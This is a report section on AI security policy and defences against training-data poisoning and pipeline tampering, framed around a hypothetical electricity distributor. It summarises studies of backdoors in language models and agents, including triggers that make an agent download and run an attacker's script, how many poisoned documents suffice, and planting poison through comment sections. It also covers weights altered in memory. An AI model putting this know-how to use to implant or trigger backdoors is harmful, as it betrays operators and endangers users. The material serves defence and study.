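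Membership in a designated sector doesn't keep intruders out either. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the network of the electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a company much like the example distributor. Energy and water were both designated sectors at the time.

### Doubts about a new sector

In the public debate, more people have doubts about designating AI as critical infrastructure than oppose it outright. Hayden expects at least the most capable models to be designated one day, either in a new sector or in existing ones such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the same for data-centre operators and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have reservations about how designation would work.

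Hayden predicts that agencies would fight over which of them leads an AI sector. He took part in the attempt to create a space sector, and recalls that every department had to agree on the lead agency before the documents could move forward. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in AI policy under the Trump administration, so CISA would have rivals. He also points to ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026. It lets CISA quickly convene companies about a new threat and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If that works, the government could bring in the largest AI developers one by one without ever defining an AI sector. Kolasky thinks it is still unclear whether the programme will improve on the arrangements the administration scrapped the year before.

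Kolasky worries that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so telling a seventeenth to operate like the others would give it little guidance.

CISA's leadership has become less attached to sectors. Nick Andersen, its acting director, said in March 2026 that the government shouldn't follow lead-agency designations rigidly, CyberScoop reported. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* describes a move from broad sectors towards the specific assets that adversaries are most likely to attack, which Andersen calls the "crown jewels". This suits assume-compromise planning, since a defender who expects some losses needs to know which ones matter most. It also favours the narrower proposal, because a few dozen very large data centres could be crown jewels but "AI" in general could not.

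CISA may also lack the staff. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* (November 2026) reports that the agency has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $385 million and about 867 positions, some of them in infrastructure protection and in work with industry. CISA has also been hiring, and Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reports nearly 200 job offers in June. If the proposed cuts go through, CISA would have little time to lead an AI sector. The American Security Project therefore pairs its proposal with a request for more money and staff at CISA.

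Another objection is that operators will do no more than a fixed checklist requires. Travis Rosiek supports designation, but in a column for SC Media he warns against a "compliance ceiling" and argues that rigid checklists go out of date almost immediately. He would rather have operators assume compromise and prove that they can restore trusted systems. Rosiek works for Rubrik, which sells data-recovery products, so his advice matches his employer's business.

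The objection is still sound. If a rule required weekly copies of the weights, and an intruder had arrived before the oldest copy was made, the distributor could pass its audit and still have nothing safe to restore. But the objection applies to the security baselines, not to the designation, which contains no checklist. A baseline could also require a result, such as a rehearsed recovery from a copy that predates a simulated intrusion, which would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

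Industry's position is less definite. Flynn did not address designation in his testimony, but he supported the administration's voluntary approach and warned that overly broad measures aimed at one layer of AI could have unintended effects on others. Companies that share this view might welcome free threat intelligence but resist the baselines that both proposals attach to it.

### Britain and the European Union

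Britain tried something close to the American Security Project's idea in September 2024, when it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. Data centres gained a dedicated team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and coordination with the emergency services in a crisis. The designation did not impose new security duties, so the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to add them. The bill proposed to regulate data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself.

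Britain's critical infrastructure designation covers all data centres, whatever they run. This avoids any argument about which ones count as AI data centres, but it leaves out the models.

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 imposes duties on most medium-sized and large companies in the sectors it lists, including providers of cloud computing and data-centre services. They must manage cyber risk, including the risk from suppliers, and be able to restore their systems from backups. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For the most important class of companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national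 law, and many were late.

NIS2 has no category for AI developers. A developer that sells access to its model online may count as a cloud provider, but one that only publishes weights for download probably does not. The rules for data-centre services exclude sites that a company runs only for its own use. The directive does cover electricity distributors, so a European counterpart of the example distributor would have to manage the risks of its work-order agent as part of its network and information systems, even though the directive was not written with agents in mind.

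The American proposals would follow Britain in granting critical infrastructure status first and imposing duties later. The European approach is clearer about what a company must do. It also fits the distributor's problem better, because it puts the duty on the operator that depends on the AI system, wherever the model came from.

### The American position in December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States had not announced a critical infrastructure sector for AI. On 2 December, the administration grouped AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers together and listed "our critical infrastructure providers" separately, in a statement quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). CISA's strategy to 2030, issued in October, treats AI as a technology to assess, deploy and secure, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to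 6G* (2026).

The main federal instrument is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives federal agencies tasks with deadlines, most of them 30 or 60 days after signature, but does not designate anything as critical infrastructure.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | CISA issues directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and helps agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools |
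| 2 July 2026 | The Treasury, with NSA and CISA, forms a voluntary clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches |
| 1 August 2026 | Agencies set up a classified process to measure models' hacking ability; NSA's director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models" |
| 1 August 2026 | Agencies design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them |

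CISA's directives bind federal agencies, not AI companies. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In effect, the order treats AI mainly as a source of attacks and a tool for defence, and it has no rule on how developers must protect their weights or training data.

Two related legal issues were unsettled at the end of the year. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they exchange information about threats. Flynn had asked Congress in June for a long-term renewal, but Reuters reported in November that the law was due to expire in December. Its expiry would hurt information sharing among AI companies whether or not the president designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. President Trump's AI task force was also discussing national standards for developers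 to report safety incidents. Those standards could provide part of what the two proposals expect from designation.

House Democrats signalled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new regulation, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2 December 2026). Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

The June order offers the example distributor some practical help. It lists local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks among the operators that should get easier access to security tools and, where appropriate, to the most capable models. The distributor could use such a model to search its work-order software for flaws, but it would still have to find out for itself whether anyone had tampered with its training data.

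## How can training data be protected if some of it is already poisoned?

The developer of the example distributor's model first trained it from scratch, a stage called pretraining, on a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. The distributor then fine-tunes the model every week on 40,000 maintenance reports. An attacker could have poisoned either collection, but the distributor can inspect only the reports. How much protection is needed depends partly on how many poisoned documents an attack takes.

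### How much poison is enough

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed an attacker who controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter (here, the word fragments a model reads, not the login credentials in the Drift theft), a common rule for how much data a model needs. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

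Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. This behaviour is harmless, and the researchers could measure it during pretraining without training the model further.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned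 an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger: raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and the distributor's has 70 billion, so the result may not hold for a model of that size. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the finding more cautiously as one about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent. In a separate test, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The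 researchers also put the documents into the dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how hard that would be for an outsider.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a victim's own request might include.

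*SilentCall* (2026) covers the stage that the distributor controls. It reports 161 runs in which researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent on varying mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The table compares the three experiments. The results for Hu and colleagues are for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its clean training. There, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

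| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 100 | No backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 250 | Backdoor at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Attacker's script after a rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Attacker's script after a rare string | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |
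| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Attacker's script after an ordinary file path | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | Fewer than 750 | No backdoor |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | From about 1,000 | Backdoor in many runs |

So 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every attack. Ten times as many barely installed the rare-string attack, and the 92.7 per cent result took about half a million. The number needed may also change during a training run, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size.

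The *SilentCall* result is the closest to the distributor's situation. Clean data did not protect the model, since the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however few clean ones surrounded them. The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden, because a model trained on too few of them also misbehaved without the trigger. The distributor's contractors write 2,000 reports in total, well above 750, while a single contractor who writes 50 is well below. But the distributor's model is much larger and an attacker might want a different behaviour, so it would be rash to treat 750 as a safety limit.

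### Are larger models easier to poison?

The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They describe these as frontier models, though all date from 2024 or before. Each model saw 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 per cent, or 100, were harmful. In most families the larger models learned the bad behaviour faster, whether it was answering dangerous questions or adopting a political slant, but in the Gemma 2 family they learned it more slowly. The study also tested a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The evidence that larger models learned this faster was suggestive but inconclusive.

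Hu and colleagues also found that the attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1 per cent of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found nearly the opposite after fine-tuning. They poisoned models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the heaviest dose shifted the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning, and smaller models generally kept more of the effect. Fine-tuning may remove a vague preference more easily than a fixed command. Neither group tested a model near 70 billion parameters, so the distributor can't assume that its model's size helps or hurts.

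Graf and colleagues also estimated how often planted text would reach a training set. They simulated an attack through public comment sections, where anyone can add text to somebody else's page, without posting anything on live sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 per cent had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to clean web data. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements don't work because their text never appears in the extracted page.

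Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

### Choosing sources and holding data in quarantine

The simplest defence is to leave out data from people the organisation has no reason to trust, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies call effective. This matters for data from the web because many public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what later downloaders receive. In a separate guide published in May 2025, the Centre and American, British and New Zealand agencies put the cost of buying enough of such a dataset to poison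 it at about $1,000, and in one case at $60.

The distributor could drop its 2,000 contractor reports, but it would lose 5 per cent of the total and perhaps all its information about the kinds of fault that only contractors repair. The other 38,000 reports could still be poisoned, because attackers can hijack employees' accounts too. The distributor's only control over the pretraining data is its choice of developer. The May 2025 guide advises customers to ask for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material, but the certificate can't cover poison the developer hasn't found.

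Quarantine means storing new data on an isolated system, testing it there and moving it into the main collection only if it passes. The distributor could compare each contractor report with the original work order and the crew's timesheet. It could also hold every report for four weeks, so that if someone discovers a stolen account within that time, none of the thief's reports reach the model. If a hijacking lasted from March to September, however, only the last four weeks' reports would still be in quarantine when someone noticed.

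### What a hash proves

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different string. The distributor can hash each report on arrival, store the hash, and hash the report again just before training. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the report in between.

A hash depends only on a file's contents, so a false report gets as valid a hash as a true one. It also can't reveal anything that happened before the file was first hashed. Suppose a hijacked contractor account submits a false report about a damaged power line on Monday and the distributor hashes it on Tuesday. On Saturday the hashes match because the file hasn't changed since Tuesday, and the model trains on the false report.

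Hashes can stop one of two attacks on web data, but not the other. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired web address and replaces its contents after a dataset's curator has listed it. If the curator computed a hash at the time of listing, the downloader can detect the change and discard the file. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot. Wikipedia takes snapshots twice a month at known times, and the May 2025 guide cites an analysis in which attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. A hash doesn't help here because the snapshot already contains the false edit when it is hashed. A better defence is to take snapshots at unpredictable times.

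A hash alone also fails if the intruder can replace the stored hash along with the file. A digital signature makes that replacement detectable, because the signer signs the hash with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The same guide recommends signing the original data, having whoever makes a later revision sign it too, and stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check. This would protect the distributor's collection from an intruder on the storage server, but not from a thief with the contractor's laptop, who may also have the signing key.

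### Why filters miss poison

Developers already filter web data heavily, but the filters screen for poor writing, and poison can be well written. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant. Hu and colleagues wrote much of their poison as ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. This prose was more effective than sample conversations that demonstrated the attack, and it is also harder to filter.

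A filter must also catch nearly all the poison. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, an attacker who plants 500 defeats a filter that catches half of them, and one who plants 5,000 defeats a filter that catches 95 per cent. Graf and colleagues found that having another model rewrite the training text removed gibberish-style poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims came through with their meaning intact.

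The distributor is better placed to filter its data than a developer with a web-sized dataset. Suppose 50 of its 40,000 reports are false, and a filter catches 90 per cent of false reports and wrongly flags 1 per cent of true ones. It would flag 45 false reports and about 400 true ones, which two people could read in a few days. The five false reports it missed would probably be too few to install a backdoor of the kinds in the table. At web scale, wrongly flagging 1 per cent of true documents would produce many millions of false alarms, too many for people to read.

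### Provenance records and versioned snapshots

Provenance records make it possible to find poisoned data later, though they don't prevent poisoning. The guide of May 2025 recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change existing ones without detection, so every correction becomes a new entry. For each report, the distributor would record the account that submitted it, the time, any later edits and the training runs that used it.

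When the distributor learns in September that someone took over a contractor's account in March, it can use the ledger to find and remove that account's reports. Without the ledger, it would have to discard every contractor report since March or keep them all. But the ledger traces reports only to the login that submitted them, so if the attacker also used a second account that nobody has identified, that account's reports stay in the training data.

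A versioned snapshot is a fixed copy of the whole collection used for a particular training run. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of the same web page, so that a developer can treat text recently added by strangers as riskier. The distributor could compare its own weekly snapshots to see whether anyone has rewritten an old report. Snapshots also make a clean rebuild possible, though how long to keep them is a decision for recovery planning.

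Deleting the false reports doesn't repair the model, because training on them has already changed the weights. The distributor has to retrain from weights it has reason to trust, which may mean the developer's original download. It can restore the data from the snapshot taken before the takeover and lose six months of honest reports, or take the latest snapshot and remove only the reports the ledger traces to the hijacked account. The second option keeps far more data, but leaves in any false reports the ledger fails to trace.

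### Voting among 50 classifiers

All these measures try to keep poison out or find it afterwards. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a method that tolerates a limited amount of poison without identifying it. The method works for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list. The distributor might want a classifier to check from a crew's notes whether a fault is repaired or still open before the agent closes a work order.

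The distributor divides its 40,000 reports into 50 fixed groups of about 800 and trains a separate classifier on each group. When new notes arrive, all 50 classifiers vote and the majority label is used. If 38 vote "still open" and 12 vote "repaired", the result is "still open".

Each report belongs to one group, so a poisoned report can affect only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from "still open" to "repaired", which costs the leader one vote and gives the other side one. If *p* poisoned reports each switch a different classifier, the count becomes 38 − *p* against 12 + *p*. "Still open" keeps its majority as long as

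38 − *p* > 12 + *p*, which means *p* < 13.

Up to 12 poisoned reports therefore can't change the answer. With 12, the vote would be 26 to 24, and 13 would tie it at 25 each. Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed rule, so the guarantee rises to 13 if that rule favours the leading label. Several poisoned reports in the same group can change only one vote.

The argument also works in reverse, so it can be applied to data that may already contain poison. If the present collection gives a vote of 38 to 12 and at most 12 of its reports are poisoned, removing those reports would not change the answer, and the distributor doesn't need to know which ones they are. But the guarantee covers only whether poison has changed the answer, and the classifiers may still be wrong for ordinary reasons. It also has to be worked out separately for each set of notes. A vote of 27 to 23 on another set would protect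 against only one poisoned report, or two if a tie would go to the current answer.

Levine and Feizi assign each item to a group by its content, so that adding one item can't move the others. Altering an existing report then counts as two changes, because the original leaves one group and the new version may land in another. The distributor could avoid this by using work-order numbers to assign reports, provided the contractor can't choose or change them.

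It could go further and put all of a contractor's reports in the same group. The same derivation then applies with accounts in place of reports. A hijacked account could file 500 false reports and still switch only one vote, and it would take 13 hijacked accounts to threaten a vote of 38 to 12. Under random grouping, one account with 50 false reports could get them into well over 12 groups. But each classifier would learn from fewer authors and might do worse on everyone else's notes.

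The main drawback is lower accuracy, even without this refinement. On 39,209 images of German traffic signs, a dataset close in size to the distributor's, Levine and Feizi got 89.2 per cent accuracy with 50 groups, and at least half the test images were guaranteed safe against 20 added or removed training images. With 100 groups, accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent and the guarantee fell to 4 images, because each classifier had too little to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, 50 groups gave 70.2 per cent accuracy and a guarantee against 9 changed images. However the data is grouped, the guarantee can't cover more changes than half the number of groups.

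The method also covers hidden triggers, provided the trigger would not fool classifiers trained without poisoned data, an assumption stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantee somewhat by using each item to train several classifiers in a controlled way. Further gains may be limited, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. That holds only if the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

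The method works poorly for large generative models. The votes of 50 classifiers choosing between "repaired" and "still open" are easy to count, but 50 language models asked to write an email would produce 50 different emails. The models could vote on each successive word instead, but then the guarantee would have to hold at every word, and a narrow vote on any of them could change the rest of the text. Fifty fine-tuned copies of the distributor's model would also take up 7 terabytes, and all of them would have to run for every answer.

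The copies would not be independent either, because all 50 would start from the same downloaded weights. If someone poisoned the pretraining data, every copy could carry the same backdoor, and all 50 might vote for the attacker's chosen answer. The same problem arises if the 50 small classifiers rely on one shared language model to read the reports. Training 50 language models from scratch on separate data would avoid this, but each would see only 2 per cent of the text, and hardly anyone could afford it.

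### If prevention works better than detection

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies of seven other countries write that "preventative measures are often more effective than detection for data risks". This is in tension with the assume-compromise principle, under which organisations plan for prevention to fail. The agencies give no figures for the claim, but the experiments support it. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3, so ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Looking for backdoors in a finished model is a separate and difficult subject.

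Even if the agencies are right, the distributor has reason to plan for poisoned data as well as vet contractors. The agencies compare preventing poison with detecting it, and some of the defences above do neither. Partition voting gives the same answer whether or not anyone has noticed the poison. A ledger and snapshots limit the damage once the distributor learns of a compromise from another source, such as a contractor who reports a stolen laptop. The agencies' guidance includes provenance tracking and a form of ensemble, in which developers train several models on different data and investigate when one disagrees. The agencies warn that ensembles may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

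Assuming compromise also changes prevention. A distributor that expects some accounts to be hostile will ask how many reports any one account can put into a training run, and may set a cap. A cap of 100 would be far below the level at which backdoors took hold in *SilentCall*, but it may still not be safe, because Bowen and colleagues taught models cruder kinds of bad behaviour with 100 harmful examples or fewer. Vetting contractors more carefully lowers the chance that an account is hostile, and the cap limits what a hostile account can do if the vetting fails.

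Another reason to assume compromise early is that a ledger started in September can't show who wrote what in March. The distributor also can't take a snapshot of a collection's original contents after someone has altered them. It has to pay for both the ledger and the snapshots while it still believes its data is clean.

The distributor can follow the agencies and put prevention first for its own 40,000 reports. Protecting the pretraining data was the developer's job, and pretraining is already finished. The distributor can't quarantine, filter or vote on text it has never seen, and Hu and colleagues show that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean data. Banerjee and Aarne likewise include a layer of protection designed for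 the possibility that nobody can ever be certain of a model's integrity. The distributor therefore has to decide what the agent may do with a work order on the assumption that its model already contains a backdoor.

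## How can a model be checked if its training pipeline may have been tampered with?

An intruder in the training pipeline can corrupt a model's weights during or after training, even if the training data is clean. The distributor in our example can look for such tampering by verifying the records of how its machines produced the model, or by examining the finished model for hidden behaviour.

### From training code to the serving machine

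Every week the distributor's pipeline installs software packages, runs a training job, tests the result and puts the new weights in a registry, from which the serving machine loads its model. During training it also saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished weights. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps.

| Step | What an attacker could alter | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | A software package that the training code uses | The code is sound, but the package changes reports as it reads them |
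| Training job | The script, its settings or the mix of data | The model learns something nobody intended |
| Checkpoints | The downloaded starting weights, or a copy saved partway through | Later training builds on a corrupted model |
| Evaluation | The test questions or the code that scores them | A bad model passes |
| Model file | Ordinary code hidden in the file | Malware runs when a machine loads the model |
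| Registry | The file behind a version name | The distributor deploys a model it never trained |
| Serving machine | The weights in memory, or the software that runs them | A sound file gives corrupted answers |

Different teams usually handle these stages, and models sit in storage between them. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that a malicious insider could alter stored weights if permissions are too loose. It recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying the signature before the next stage uses it. It also recommends pinning, which means fixing each software package to an exact version and checking its hash before installation. Pinning kept some LiteLLM customers safe, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was already compromised.

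### Model files that run code

For years, programmers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Loading the file therefore runs a program written by whoever made it. That program could send the distributor's passwords to an attacker and then load a model that works normally.

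A weight-only format such as safetensors contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. The file starts with a short header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest is plain numbers, which the program copies into memory.

A safe weights format stops an attacker from hiding malware in a weights file, but not from planting a backdoor in the model, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights that the format allows. The distributor must also trust the program that loads the file. Since January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has by default loaded only weights and a few harmless types of data. Three months later, its maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could run code in older versions despite that restriction. Model repositories may also include separate scripts, as the fake OpenAI repository did, and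 a safe weights format doesn't protect against malicious ones.

### Signatures, attestations and approvals

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. One signature covers all 140 gigabytes of the distributor's model, and anyone who verifies it can detect an added, missing or altered file.

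A signature shows who released a model's files but, like a hash, can't reveal earlier tampering, so a backdoored model can have a valid signature. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes this as the gap between authenticating a model's source and establishing how it behaves.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that extends the evidence back to the build. The platform that runs the job, rather than the developer, writes a statement linking the finished file's hash to the code and inputs that produced it. At the first of three build levels, the statement only has to exist; at the second, a hosted platform signs it; and at the third, the platform also isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key where the job's own code can't reach it. The distributor can treat a training job as a build and list the data and starting weights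 as inputs, though SLSA doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

In-toto, a related framework, can cover the whole chain. The owner signs a layout that names each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. Suppose the distributor's layout has four steps: collect reports, fine-tune, test and release. If someone replaces the weights between fine-tuning and testing, the file being tested won't match the one fine-tuning produced, and verification fails.

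An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a similar manifest for the training data that records exact versions, origins, hashes, token counts and every transformation applied. An inventory does not block attacks, but it would have let the distributor identify, within minutes of the LiteLLM disclosure, which of its models came from a machine with the altered package.

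Two-person approval prevents any employee from changing the pipeline or releasing a model alone. It works best on changes people can read, such as ten lines in a training script. A reviewer can't check 70 billion changed weights by reading them, so the distributor should let only the pipeline's own account write weights to the registry.

| Check | Attacker it stops | Whom it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
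| Model signing | Someone who swaps or edits the model after its release | The signer, and everyone involved before the signature |
| SLSA provenance | Someone with a developer's account who uploads a model built elsewhere | The build platform, and the suppliers of its code and data |
| In-toto | Someone who alters files between steps or skips a step | Everyone who signs a step, and the owner who wrote the layout |
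| AI bill of materials | Nobody directly | Whoever compiled the inventory |
| Two-person approval | One insider, or a thief with one stolen account | The second person, and whoever runs the system that enforces the rule |

All five are worth having, and none costs much compared with training. But an attacker who controls the training job can still produce a bad model with complete, valid records.

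### Why a second training run may prove nothing

Developers of ordinary software can detect a corrupted build machine with reproducible builds, in which several people compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the results. If the project has removed incidental differences such as timestamps, uncompromised machines produce identical files, so a mismatch means something went wrong on at least one machine.

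It does not carry over to model training, because two untampered runs usually produce different weights. Training uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data, and computers round their arithmetic, which makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total becomes 101. The parallel units of an AI chip may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over thousands of training steps.

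Comparing behaviour instead of weights doesn't solve the problem. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, twice with the same settings but different random seeds. He also planted a backdoor in another model, Phi-2, by changing about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion parameters (0.0002 per cent). On eight reference prompts, the predictions of the two GPT-2 runs differed about 3,770 times as much as those of the backdoored and original Phi-2. The exact ratio means little because GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models, but a tampered copy can be much closer to its original than one untampered training run is to another.

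Training can be made deterministic, so that repeating a run gives the same result. The distributor can fix the random seeds, software versions and type of chip, and use the slower deterministic mode that frameworks such as PyTorch offer. In Verde, a system that researchers at the company Gensyn described in 2025, several computers run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged and recomputes only that step to see which computer was wrong. A companion library fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different types of chip give identical results. The scheme works if at least one of the computers runs the job correctly.

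The distributor could realistically repeat each week's fine-tuning on a second provider's machines, with different administrators, for about double the computing cost. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat in full, but an auditor could rerun some segments between saved checkpoints. If there are 100 segments and an attacker interfered with one, rerunning ten at random gives only a 10 per cent chance of catching the interference.

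A perfect match shows that both runs followed the same recipe, so an intruder on one machine didn't change the result. But if both runs used the same poisoned reports or corrupted package, they will produce the same bad model.

### A sound file on a tampered machine

Even if the distributor verifies a model's signature when loading it, the model can give corrupted answers if someone alters the machine running it. Hardware attestation addresses part of this risk. As the machine starts, it computes hashes of its firmware, operating system and other software, and a chip signs them with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. A remote service then compares the hashes with an approved list. NVIDIA describes a version in which the service releases the model's decryption key only after this check succeeds.

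Attestation stops an intruder or a dishonest cloud administrator who has replaced the machine's software. The distributor still has to trust the chip maker and whoever keeps the approved list. A training machine can produce the same evidence, which would strengthen an SLSA statement, but an approved machine will still train on poisoned data. A measurement at start-up also can't reveal later changes to the weights in memory.

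In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated a change of that kind on an NVIDIA platform. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN wire story, Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered a model's weights in a running machine. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute. It generally requires network access to one of two auxiliary devices in the server, and it works only if the operator has turned off certain protections.

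Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware, so the demonstration also advertises its business. The firm's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), presents the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. But an NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. The spokesperson added that strong memory protections can block the attack.

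Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory without going through its main processor. These reviews support the findings, but less strongly than repeating the attack would.

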